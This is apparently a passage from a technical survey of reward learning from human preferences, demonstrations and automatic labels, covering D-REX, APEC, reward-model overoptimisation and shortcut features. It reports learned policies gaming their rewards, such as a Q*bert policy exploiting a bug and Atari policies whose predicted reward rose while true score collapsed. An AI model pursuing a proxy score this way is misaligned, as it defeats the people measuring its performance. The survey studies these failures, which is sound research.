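*GAN-Based Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration and Human Evaluative Feedback* (Huang, Juan and colleagues, 2021) combined demonstrations with ratings instead of comparisons. A trainer watches the robot and marks individual actions +1 for good or −1 for bad. Reaching the goal earns a mark between +2 and +6, and failing earns one between −2 and −6, depending on the task. A second network, H, learns to predict these marks. The program marks every demonstrated action +1 to save the trainer some work.

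The robot's reward is then a weighted sum of two parts:

reward = discriminator's part + α · H(s, a).

Training has two stages. In the first, α is small, so the robot mostly imitates the demonstrations while H learns from the ratings. This stage ends when the discriminator identifies both the expert's actions and the robot's with 99 per cent accuracy. In the second, the system freezes the discriminator, increases α and trains the policy further. H can keep learning from new ratings during this stage.

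The first stage ends while the robot is still easy to tell from the expert, whereas adversarial training usually aims to make the two indistinguishable. Freezing the discriminator at that point gives a reward that no longer changes with the policy and still separates good actions from bad. But the discriminator has learned to detect only the faults of the policy it last trained against.

Huang and colleagues tested six tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated hopper and cheetah run. They report that the combination reached optimal or near-optimal performance even when the demonstrations were poor. Adversarial imitation alone did no better than its demonstrations and sometimes did worse. They attribute the difference to the two kinds of feedback complementing each other.

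A robot trained on ratings can outperform its demonstrator because ratings can reward actions that the demonstrator never took. However, Huang and colleagues chose the best-performing α for each task, which again requires a way to measure performance. A wrong rating also affects the reward more directly than a wrong comparison does, because H learns the rating itself. People are also less consistent at scoring than at comparing.

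### Ranking by noise

Someone who has demonstrations but no preference labels can make labels by degrading the robot's behaviour on purpose. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, called their method D-REX. It works in four steps:

1. A network learns to copy the demonstrator's actions.
2. The program runs this policy at several noise levels. At a noise level of 0.3, for example, the robot takes a random action 30 per cent of the time.
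3. For any two recordings with different noise levels, the program labels the less noisy one as preferred.
4. A reward model trains on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, and a new policy trains on its rewards.

For the simulated hopper and cheetah, the team used one demonstration of 1,000 steps and made five recordings at each of 20 noise levels. These 100 recordings gave 4,750 labelled pairs without any human comparisons, leaving out pairs with the same noise level.

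The labels are right as long as more noise usually makes the behaviour worse, which requires the copied policy to be clearly better than random. Brown and colleagues confirmed that performance on the two robots and seven Atari games fell almost steadily as they added noise.

Policies trained on the resulting reward beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. The hopper scored 2,072, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration, but adversarial imitation did better, with 2,700. The cheetah scored 973, compared with 188 for the best demonstration. The exception was the game Pong, where the demonstrations averaged 3.7 points and the trained policy scored −9.5. In another game, Q*bert, the policy scored more than 22,000 by exploiting a known bug.

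These scores overstate how reliable the method is. Brown and colleagues trained each policy three times and reported the best of the three, which they could identify only because they had the true reward. The hopper's scores had a standard deviation of 1,574, about three-quarters of their average.

They also proved when a learned reward must lead to a policy better than the demonstrator, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

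demonstrator's shortfall > ε_Φ + 2 · ε_max / (1 − γ).

The shortfall is how much worse the demonstrator is than the best possible policy. ε_Φ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, ε_max is the largest error in the reward for any state, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, ε_max is multiplied by 200, so an error of 0.01 requires a shortfall of more than 2. A nearly perfect demonstrator leaves little room for improvement, so any error in the reward may outweigh the possible gain.

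In theory, comparisons reduce this error quickly. If each one rules out a random half of the remaining possible rewards, seven are enough to rule out 99 per cent. But pairs ranked by noise are far from random, because they all contrast more skilled behaviour with clumsier behaviour. The 4,750 labels therefore contain much less information than the same number of random comparisons would.

Training on these labels also cannot correct the demonstrator's mistakes, because the reward model learns to favour whatever behaviour is more common when little noise is added to the actions. If the demonstrator's hopper drags its foot, random actions will make the dragging less regular, and the labels will favour dragging. A person comparing the same clips could judge the dragging to be a fault.

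Noise rankings have also done worse than other uses of a demonstration. *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* tested a version of PEBBLE that began with labels from noise rankings and then received ordinary preference labels. This version learned more slowly than the combined discriminator with one demonstration.

### Ranking by stage of training

*Improving Reward Model Generalization from Adversarial Process Enhanced Preferences* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes APEC, which ranks policies by when they appeared in training. APEC runs adversarial imitation on the demonstrations and saves the intermediate policies. It then pairs an early policy with a much later one, labels the later one's behaviour as preferred, and trains an ordinary reward model on these labels.

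The two policies have to come from distant stages of training because a policy does not improve at every step. A policy from round 50 may be worse than one from round 45, but it is very likely to be better than one from round 5. Zhang and colleagues prove that the pairs they select are in the right order.

APEC is meant to cover a wider range of behaviour than noise rankings do. Adding noise makes a single policy clumsier in a single way, whereas a policy in training goes through many kinds of failure and partial success. A reward model trained on this behaviour should be able to evaluate more of what a new policy will try. On eight simulated control tasks, some with camera images as input, Zhang and colleagues report that the labels covered more behaviour than those of other automatic methods, the learned rewards were closer to the true ones, and the final policies performed better. APEC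 is therefore the natural replacement for noise rankings when only demonstrations are available.

In APEC, the discriminator's output guides the policies during imitation, but the final robot learns from a reward model that stays fixed as the policy changes. The discriminator's training therefore only has to make later policies better than earlier ones. Unlike in the earlier methods, the discriminator doesn't have to produce a stable reward or label any pairs.

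However, APEC still relies on the demonstrations to determine what counts as improvement. Imitation makes the robot more like the demonstrator, so a policy from late in training is likely to share the demonstrator's bad habits, and APEC will then label those habits as preferred.

### Would a separate network do better?

No published study seems to have compared a separate discriminator with a reward model that labels its own data, using the same human answers for both. That comparison would be needed to justify a second network. Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues tested a self-labelling reward model, and Park and colleagues did not test a separate discriminator.

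The published scores do not settle this question either, because Zhan and colleagues used a different algorithm and different tasks from SURF's and did not report how many human answers their discriminator had learned from. The SURF paper states its label budgets, and its baseline used the same number of labels, so its results are better evidence that self-labelling saves labels than the 2020 results are that a separate discriminator does. SURF's results also show that much of the saving is possible without a second network.

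A fair test could use SURF's window task and its 400 labels. One group of robots would learn from those labels alone, and a second would also learn from pseudo-labels that the reward model gives to unlabelled pairs. For a third group, a discriminator trained on the same 400 labels would label those pairs instead. All three groups would need the same cropping and policy training, and the second and third would also need the same confidence filter, because each of these affects the score.

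A fourth group would help explain any advantage of the discriminator. PEBBLE already trains three reward models from different starting weights, and two of them could label pairs for the third. If this worked as well as the discriminator, the benefit would come from getting labels from another model, not from the discriminator's binary output. The experiment should also measure how often each source of labels agrees with the teacher on new pairs as the robot improves.

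## Experiments on how learned stand-ins fail

A learned judge can score familiar behaviour accurately and still fail on the behaviour a robot produces later in training. Experiments have shown this when all the labels come from early behaviour, when a policy trains too long against one learned score, and when the judge relies on features unrelated to the task. Most of these experiments had only one learned model between the labeller and the policy, so these risks apply to any learned reward, and replacing the person with a discriminator adds others.

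### Labels from early behaviour

A reward model's scores may be too high or too low for segments unlike those the person compared. These errors do not cancel out, because training moves the policy towards whatever the model scores highly. The robot ends up spending its time where the scores are too high and rarely goes where they are too low.

For example, suppose an untrained hopper falls over almost at once. In these early clips, a hopper that leans forward more travels further before it falls, so the person prefers it. The reward model learns that leaning is good, which is true of those clips. Once the hopper can stay upright, the same reward makes it lean until it topples.

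Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when every label is collected at the start of training. Normally their system collected some labels at the start and the rest at a falling rate, which roughly halved each time the number of training steps doubled. With early labels alone, the policies did poorly. The team attributed this to the reward model capturing only part of the true reward, so that maximising it led to bizarre behaviour. In the game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably gave the reward model much more information about losing points than about winning them.

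Even labels from every stage of training may not be enough if a different policy is then trained on the learned reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Each policy first imitated an expert's recorded play and then learned from preference labels. A scripted teacher supplied 6,800 labels per run, 500 of them at the start. The team then froze the reward model from each game's best run and trained a new policy on it from scratch.

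A new policy trained on the finished reward model did not do significantly better than the original ones in any of the nine games, although a reward model that no longer changes might be expected to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy did much worse, and its game score collapsed while the predicted reward rose dramatically.

The original runs used the same kind of reward model, but it kept receiving new labels. When a policy began to exploit an error in the reward, the teacher labelled clips of the new behaviour, and those labels corrected the model. Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop temporarily in some of these runs as the predicted reward rose, but they found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen. The labels came from the true score, so human error cannot explain the failures.

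Part of the weakness was in the timing of the learned rewards. The predicted total generally followed the true total well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. If a model gives credit for approaching a prize as well as for taking it, a player can collect that credit repeatedly by approaching and backing away. Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another, because a clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100.

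### When nobody can keep labelling

The remedy in both studies was to keep collecting labels, the work a stand-in is supposed to save. Collecting more labels is also not always possible. *Learning Preferences without Interaction for Cooperative AI* (2025), on software agents that work with people, notes that people typically give only a little feedback on recorded behaviour and cannot take part while the agent trains.

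In *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences*, Zhang, Bao and Kashima (2024) addressed this case by adding "virtual preferences", which compare the robot's current behaviour with the recorded data. The human labels cover only the recorded data, so the added comparisons let the reward model adapt as the robot's behaviour changes. The researchers report that the method was effective on continuous-control tasks, the family that includes the simulated robots. Comparing new segments with old ones also links separate batches of data, which a discriminator needs when it learns from several of them.

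Something other than a person has to decide which segment wins a virtual comparison. If the recorded segment always won, the method would resemble adversarial imitation and would penalise a robot for doing better than the recordings.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace and Schölkopf, 2024) still uses a person's preferences but simulates new behaviour instead of running it on a robot. The method learns a model of the environment from recorded data, and the person compares segments simulated with that model. It makes pessimistic assumptions about behaviour that the data do not cover. Its theoretical guarantee depends on how well the data cover the best policy, so the method cannot make up for recordings that contain nothing close to that policy's behaviour.

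A robot can still learn something new from fixed recordings. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) selected pairs from a fixed dataset for comparison and then trained the policy on the same dataset, without further practice. Some of the resulting policies performed tasks not explicitly shown in the recordings. Training of this kind usually keeps a policy close to the recorded behaviour, where the labels still apply, whereas the policies in the 2017 and 2018 experiments were free to move away from it. The benchmarks were also favourable, because the team chose or designed them to suit reward learning.

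### Overoptimisation

In the three Atari games that went wrong, the learned score kept rising while true performance fell, which is called overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can train before this happens. They studied text generation, not robots. The policy writes a response to an instruction, and a reward model scores the response.

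Measuring this with people would take very many judgements, so the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

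They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. Either way, the team measured how far the responses had moved from those of the initial policy by

d = √KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 responses gives a KL of 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 gives 10.0.

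The gain in gold score, R, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constant α determines how fast the score rises at first, and β determines how quickly the gain disappears. With best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α / (2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n would peak at a distance of 2, which means choosing from about 150 responses.

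The team found these formulas by trying different ones, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

### What changed the curve

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimise. With the policy and the number of labels fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α could stay the same for every proxy size, so a larger proxy gave a later and higher peak.

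More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size barely beat guessing. Using four times as many labels improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same labels did not improve it. This threshold may not apply to robots, since simulated robots learned well from 700 labels in 2017.

The size of the policy made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the team warns that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty limited the fall in the gold score but did not make the proxy more accurate.

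Random errors in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1. Then for each extra point of proxy score, the true score rises by 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, points on average. It rises more slowly than the proxy score but never starts to fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to distribution shift. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps. The leaning hopper is the same kind of failure.

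### Fresh labels, and who gives them

The fitted curve can also be used to estimate how much fresh labels help. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model trained on new labels at each stage. If every new model has the same α and β, and the distances add up, the final gain rises by β · d · ln k. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the gain from a single reward model falls to zero at a distance of 7.4. With four stages, the gain at the same distance would be about 5.1. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail for very short stages.

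In this calculation, the new labels come from the gold model, which is correct by definition, but in the 2020 method most new labels come from the discriminator.

The same difference affects how problems can be detected. If a reward model copied the discriminator perfectly, the robot would show no overoptimisation when measured against the discriminator's judgements, but its policy could still be exploiting the discriminator's errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their experiment, which leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want.

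Overoptimisation also occurs when a language model is trained directly on preferences, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve, although this paper measured quality by how often GPT-4, a large language model, preferred the responses. Correcting for response length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

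*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) combines the amount of preference data and the distance from the initial policy in one scaling law. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled data for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results and held across different model sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods.

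All three studies used language models, so their constants should not be applied to robots. A language policy starts from a pretrained model that already writes passable answers, so keeping the policy close to that model is a reasonable precaution. A robot's policy often starts from random weights and has to move far from them to do anything useful. The Atari experiments suggest that performance can also fall as the learned score rises in tasks other than text, but they do not show where performance would peak for a walking robot.

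### Accurate for the wrong reason

A discriminator sometimes classifies its training examples correctly by using a feature unrelated to the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) reports this in adversarial imitation, where the discriminator's output is the robot's reward.

At first, the discriminator can distinguish the robot from the expert by what they do, since the expert lifts the block and the robot does not. This difference shrinks as the robot improves. The discriminator is still trained to separate the two, so it relies more and more on other differences, such as the brightness of the image. The reward then carries little information about the task, and the robot's performance gets worse.

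The team used simulated robot arms that took small camera images as input. People recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by remote control. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block. A harder version added a blue and a green block to the table, which the robot could ignore. An episode's reward was the number of its 200 steps in which the task was complete.

The team compared adversarial imitation with their own method, TRAIL. Both methods randomly distorted the training images, for example by cropping them or changing their brightness, to make them harder to memorise. Both also ended an episode when the robot seemed to be succeeding, so that successful behaviour stayed rare in the robot's data and the discriminator could keep using it to recognise the expert. The table gives the approximate best reward in the first 12 hours of training.

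| Method | Red block only | With two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation | 165 | 30 |
| Adversarial imitation, undistorted images | 115 | 5 |
| TRAIL | 155 | 180 |
| TRAIL, undistorted images | 165 | 10 |

Two irrelevant blocks reduced the reward from 165 to 30. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations, and it classified episodes with any other arrangement as the robot's. When the team started the robot's training episodes from the same arrangements, performance improved greatly. The team also recorded 25 demonstrations that the discriminator had not trained on. Its output approached 1 for the original demonstrations, but it classified the new ones as the robot's.

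TRAIL prevents this with examples that differ only in irrelevant ways. It takes the first ten frames of the expert's episodes and of the robot's, before either has done anything useful. If the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its objective on them, which makes the discriminator unlearn the features it was using to tell the expert's frames from the robot's. This was not enough without the distorted images (last row of the table). Performance gradually declined when the sets included more than about 20 frames, presumably because the later frames showed some of the task. The method requires a designer to find examples that contain no task behaviour, and some tasks may not have any.

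The team also tested how well a robot can do with a useless judge, by giving a reward of 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every robot frame, whatever the frame showed. The robot still earned about half of TRAIL's reward when there was only one block, probably because the expert's recordings remained in the policy's training data. With the extra blocks, it earned less than 5. A robot's fairly good performance is therefore weak evidence that its judge is good.

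The 2020 discriminator avoids part of this problem because both of its classes come from the robot, so it cannot separate them by differences between the expert's recordings and the robot's. But it may have only a few human answers to learn from, and could memorise accidental details of the segments those answers cover.

### Shortcuts in preference labels

Tien and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models trained directly on human comparisons also often use irrelevant features that happen to go with the preferred segments, a problem called causal confusion. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box big enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the labels fit a preference for red as well as a preference for size. The model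 may then choose a small red box over a large blue one.

The remedy, a method called ReCouPLe, is to collect a short reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A pretrained language model turns the reason and the task description into vectors (lists of numbers), and a trainable network turns each segment into a vector of the same length. A segment's reward is the dot product of its vector and the task's. ReCouPLe splits the segment's vector into one part parallel to the reason's vector and one perpendicular to it, then trains the network so that the parallel part explains the preference.

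In a small example with two numbers per vector, the reason is (1, 0), the task is (0.8, 0.6), segment A is (3, 4) and segment B is (1, 1). The total rewards are 4.8 for A and 1.4 for B. Of the 3.4 difference, 1.6 comes from the direction of the reason and 1.8 from everything else, which might include colour. An ordinary reward model only needs the total difference to favour A. The stricter of ReCouPLe's two versions has to predict the choice from the 1.6 alone, and it adds the square of the 1.8 to the training loss as a penalty.

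The team tested the method on four simulated tasks in which an arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. After training, the team swapped the colours. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which reward models that learned from images still gave the correct segment the higher reward.

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
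|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 17 | 61 | 46 | 5 |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 53 | 87 | 83 | 59 |
| Four tasks, reasons as an extra score | 81 | 97 | 95 | 83 |
| Four tasks, ReCouPLe | 96 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Before the colours were swapped, the one-task models were right 83 to 100 per cent of the time. On the pulling task, the model's accuracy fell from 100 to 5 per cent after the swap, so it had learned almost nothing but colour. No test with the original colours could have revealed this.

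The table also shows that varied data help even without reasons. Training on all four tasks raised the picking result from 17 to 53 per cent, because red meant large in some tasks and small in others. Adding the reasons as a training target, without splitting the vectors, accounts for more than half of the remaining improvement on each task.

Results were less clear when the models received object positions instead of images. In the four-task version, ReCouPLe raised accuracy on picking from 71 to 77 per cent but lowered it on pulling from 91 to 86.

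In a version with two tasks, the team varied the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task. With more comparisons, the models without reasons improved only slightly, because every new comparison contained the same link between colour and size, while ReCouPLe's accuracy on picking rose to 91 per cent. When only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason, ReCouPLe's accuracy was 78 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for a one-task model without reasons.

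The conditions in these experiments favoured the method. A program wrote the labels and the reasons, so the reasons were always available and correct. The task descriptions also mentioned "the larger cube", which matters because a reason can affect the reward only if its vector partly overlaps with the task's. If the two vectors were at right angles, the part of the reward along the reason would be zero for every segment. People may give reasons that are vague or mistaken, or that mention something the task description leaves out. Hwang and colleagues have not yet tested the method with people or on a real robot.

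### Errors that no longer reach a person

In the original Atari runs, the human labeller saw the exploitative behaviour soon after it appeared. In the 2020 method, the discriminator labels the segments instead, so the reward model inherits its errors. If the discriminator had learned to prefer red boxes, nobody would notice before the next round of training.

Ibarz and colleagues' study includes a small case of such an inherited error. In some runs, a program paired each early clip with a clip of the expert's play and labelled the expert's clip as preferred. This added 1,000 automatic labels to the 6,800 from the teacher. The extra labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a new player rarely finds any reward. In Breakout they lowered the score. The expert never used the best strategy in that game, which is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball behind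 it.

In Breakout, the teacher's labels did not fully undo the damage, even though they continued throughout training and outnumbered the automatic ones by nearly seven to one. This is weak evidence because scores in the game vary widely depending on whether a policy happens to find the tunnel. But if a discriminator supplied most of the labels, its errors would be even less likely to be corrected.

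Having a person give reasons with the answers that train the discriminator could be part of a remedy. Giving reasons only to the reward model would work less well, because if the discriminator's labels followed colour, every batch of them would push the reward model back towards colour.

### Agreement between two models

A system with a discriminator and a reward model can be checked by seeing whether the two agree. Agreement is good evidence that a label is right if the two models make their mistakes independently. For example, if each is right 80 per cent of the time, they agree on 68 per cent of pairs and are right on 94 per cent of those.

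The reward model learns from the discriminator's labels, so their mistakes are not independent. A high rate of agreement shows only that the two are about equally accurate. If they agree on 95 per cent of pairs, their accuracies differ by at most 5 percentage points, but both could be near 90 per cent or near 50. Two models that had each learned to prefer red boxes would agree almost perfectly. Gao and colleagues raise a related concern that the errors of the gold model and the proxies in their own experiment may be correlated.

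Shared errors also weaken methods that ask a person when models disagree, because models that make the same mistake do not disagree about it. In the Atari experiments, choosing pairs by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random, and it slowed training.

Ibarz and colleagues also tried a semi-supervised technique that trains a network to match the predictions of an averaged copy of itself on unlabelled Atari images. It hardly reduced the number of labels needed and made training less stable. SURF later did better on simulated robots by using confident pseudo-labels, so the earlier result may be specific to Atari images or to that technique.

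A more reliable check is to have a person judge recent pairs of segments, chosen at random rather than by either model, and compare the answers with the discriminator's. Suppose the discriminator misjudges one kind of behaviour that appears in a tenth of the new pairs. In a random sample of 50 pairs, about five of the person's answers would contradict the discriminator because of this error, although a few contradictions might instead come from the person's mistakes. The chance that the sample includes none of the behaviour is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent. At the speed of the 2017 contractors, 50 answers take less than five minutes.

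## Studies with human participants and simulated human error

A person's answers can reveal a discriminator's errors only if those answers are reliable. Most of the experiments so far avoided this problem by using a scripted teacher. To test how well those results hold for people, researchers have added errors to scripted teachers, compared people with programs on the same tasks, and replaced people with a model partway through training.

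### Simulated mistakes

The team behind *B-Pref* wrote a scripted teacher that can make errors. For each pair of segments, the program goes through four steps:

1. If neither segment's total reward reaches a threshold, the teacher skips the pair.
2. If the two totals are nearly equal, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws the winner at random, using the Bradley–Terry formula with all rewards multiplied by a constant, β. If β is 0 it guesses, and if β is infinitely large it always picks the higher total.
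4. It reverses its answer with probability ε.

The teacher can also be short-sighted, multiplying each step's reward by a power of γ so that the last step counts fully and earlier steps count progressively less. The team tested one kind of error at a time.

| Teacher | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | β infinite | Always picks the higher total |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Often wrong on close pairs, rarely on clear ones |
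| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one label in ten, however clear the pair |
| Skipping | Threshold above 0 | Gives no label if both segments are poor |
| Tying | Threshold above 0 | Calls close pairs equal |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the segment |

The thresholds for skipping and tying are a tenth of the current policy's average total reward per segment, so they rise as the robot improves.

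Short-sightedness changes the labels a great deal. In a segment of 50 steps, the first half counts for only about 7 per cent of the weighted total. Suppose segment A has a reward of 1 per step for 40 steps and 0 for the last 10, while segment B has 0.5 throughout. A has the higher true total, 40 against 25, but the lower weighted total, 3.4 against 5.0, so the short-sighted teacher always picks B.

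The team trained two simulated robots to walk and an arm to press a button and sweep an object into place, with ten runs for each teacher. They used PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method. Wrong labels reduced performance the most. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the perfect, skipping and tying teachers, but often did badly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. The team did not comment on the results for the short-sighted teacher.

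On the harder four-legged robot task, ties and skipped pairs worked even better than perfect labels. This may be because a perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when two segments are nearly equal, and training then pushes their rewards apart unnecessarily. If so, a discriminator should be able to label a pair as a tie, which it almost never can if the system records the segment with the higher output as the winner.

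*B-Pref* also tested the 2017 system's allowance for careless answers on the walker, using 500 labels from the mistaken teacher, and it hardly helped. The allowance may have been too small. It assumes that a person answers at random one time in ten, which makes 5% of answers wrong, while the mistaken teacher gets 10% wrong.

Apart from short-sightedness, the simulated errors depend only on chance and the true reward. No teacher in the benchmark consistently overlooks a particular flaw, such as a dragging foot, or prefers a particular posture, such as standing upright. *RIME* (2024), a method designed for noisy preferences, also simulates mistakes by reversing correct labels with a fixed probability. A method that succeeds with such a teacher can handle random mistakes, but may still fail when a person keeps making the same one.

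### People and programs on the same tasks

Christiano and colleagues found in their 2017 robot experiments that human labels were no more efficient than scripted ones, except on the ant task. They also compared the two on seven Atari games, using 5,500 human labels for each game. Human labels mostly did as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and they often matched the results of 40 per cent fewer scripted labels, or about 3,300.

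The team suspected that people made mistakes and that contractors on the same run judged by different standards. The contractors also worked at uneven rates, so too many labels could come from a narrow range of behaviour. A discriminator could help with this last problem because it can label clips at any time.

Q*bert and Enduro departed from the pattern. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the resulting policy beat one trained on the game's own score.

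The contractors also had detailed written instructions. For the hopper, the instructions told them to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further to the right, and to use the robot's height only to settle near-ties. For the games, they told them to play for five minutes and then judge only what happened in the clip, not how the player got into that situation. With looser instructions, people might have differed more from the program.

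People who aren't told how to judge may well take the starting situation into account. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people's choices fit a model based on regret better than one based on total reward. A segment's regret is how far its actions fall short of the best the robot could have done from the same starting point. Suppose one hopper starts off balance and recovers without gaining ground, while another starts at full speed and slows down but still travels further. A scripted teacher picks the second, but a person who judges by regret may pick the first. The study left tests with deep networks to later work. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) addresses the mismatch by influencing people to choose the way the learning system assumes. The 2017 instructions may have had a similar effect.

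A wrong assumption about how people choose can lead to worse policies. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) designed a reward model in which a step's reward can depend on earlier steps in the segment. The model also gives some steps more weight than others, because people are sensitive to striking moments. They trained this model and an ordinary reward model on the same human labels, then trained policies on recorded behaviour. The table gives average scores over eight runs, with four datasets in each row.

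| Tasks | True reward | Ordinary reward model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 59 | 20 | 49 |
| Hopper and walker | 84 | 62 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 75 |

In the mazes, the ordinary model reached about a third of the score achieved with the true reward, and the new model reached more than four-fifths. Both learned from the same answers, so human error cannot explain the difference. The 2020 discriminator could, in principle, learn such patterns too, but much of the benefit could disappear when an ordinary reward model learns from its labels.

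Kim and colleagues also found that the simpler reward models did better with scripted labels than with human ones, and warned that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), by contrast, one combination of reward model and learning algorithm did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones.

Some newer methods score only slightly lower with human labels than with scripted ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score over seven datasets of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. Two walker datasets account for the whole gap, and on one of them the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Four people with no background in robotics labelled the arm tasks, where the scores hardly changed.

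### GUIDE: a model takes over from the person

In the experiments above, people or a program supplied all the labels. In *GUIDE* (2024), Zhang, Ji and colleagues had 50 adults train agents in simple games, then replaced each person with a network that had learned to imitate them. The participants knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithms beforehand. They watched the agent live and moved a mouse over a window to score its performance at each moment on a continuous scale, rather than making comparisons.

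The program shifted the scores back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and added them to the game's own reward. The agent therefore always had some information about the goal, unlike a robot that learns from preferences alone. There were three games:

- In Bowling, the agent chooses where to start the ball and how to steer it, and earns a point for each pin.
- In Find Treasure, it explores a maze that it can see only in part. It earns 10 points for reaching the treasure and loses 1 for every step.
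- In Hide-and-Seek, it has to catch a moving opponent in a maze, with the same rewards.

While the person gave scores, a separate network learned to predict them from the game's state and the agent's action. The program held back one recording in five and stopped training the network when its predictions for those recordings stopped improving. After 10 minutes the person left, and the network's predictions replaced the person's scores for another 10 minutes.

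Zhang and colleagues compared the result with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and soft actor-critic, which used only the game's reward. They also compared it with an improved version of Deep TAMER, an earlier method in which the agent picks the action with the best predicted human rating. On the two maze games, they added a detailed reward written by experts, as an upper limit.

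In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than DDPG's, and it matched the standard algorithms in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 participants, GUIDE beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

These results do not show how much the imitating network contributed. DDPG had no human help, so GUIDE's lead after the handover could come partly or wholly from the first 10 minutes. A fair test would continue training some agents after the handover with the game's reward alone. The team checked the network only by looking at its predictions on new recordings and did not report how often the participants would have agreed with it.

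The participants also took six short tests of skills such as reaction time and mental rotation. Agents trained by the 15 highest scorers did better than average. The paper gives a correlation of 7.522 between test ranking and the agents' performance. This must be a misprint because a correlation cannot exceed 1, so the strength of the link is unclear.

### Pref-GUIDE: from scores to preferences and votes

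In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used the recordings of the same 50 people to build better stand-ins. They continued training from the agents saved at the handover, so their comparison with GUIDE isolates the effect of the stand-in much better than the original study did. They report that each person had given scores for 5 minutes in Bowling and 10 minutes in each maze game. The agents then trained without people for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games.

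The researchers first looked for inconsistent scores and found that nearly identical clips from different times in a session often got very different scores. They think people raise their standards as the agent improves, so that they criticize it for wandering around the maze after praising it for this earlier. But each clip was only three frames long, so some people may also have been reacting to what had happened just before it.

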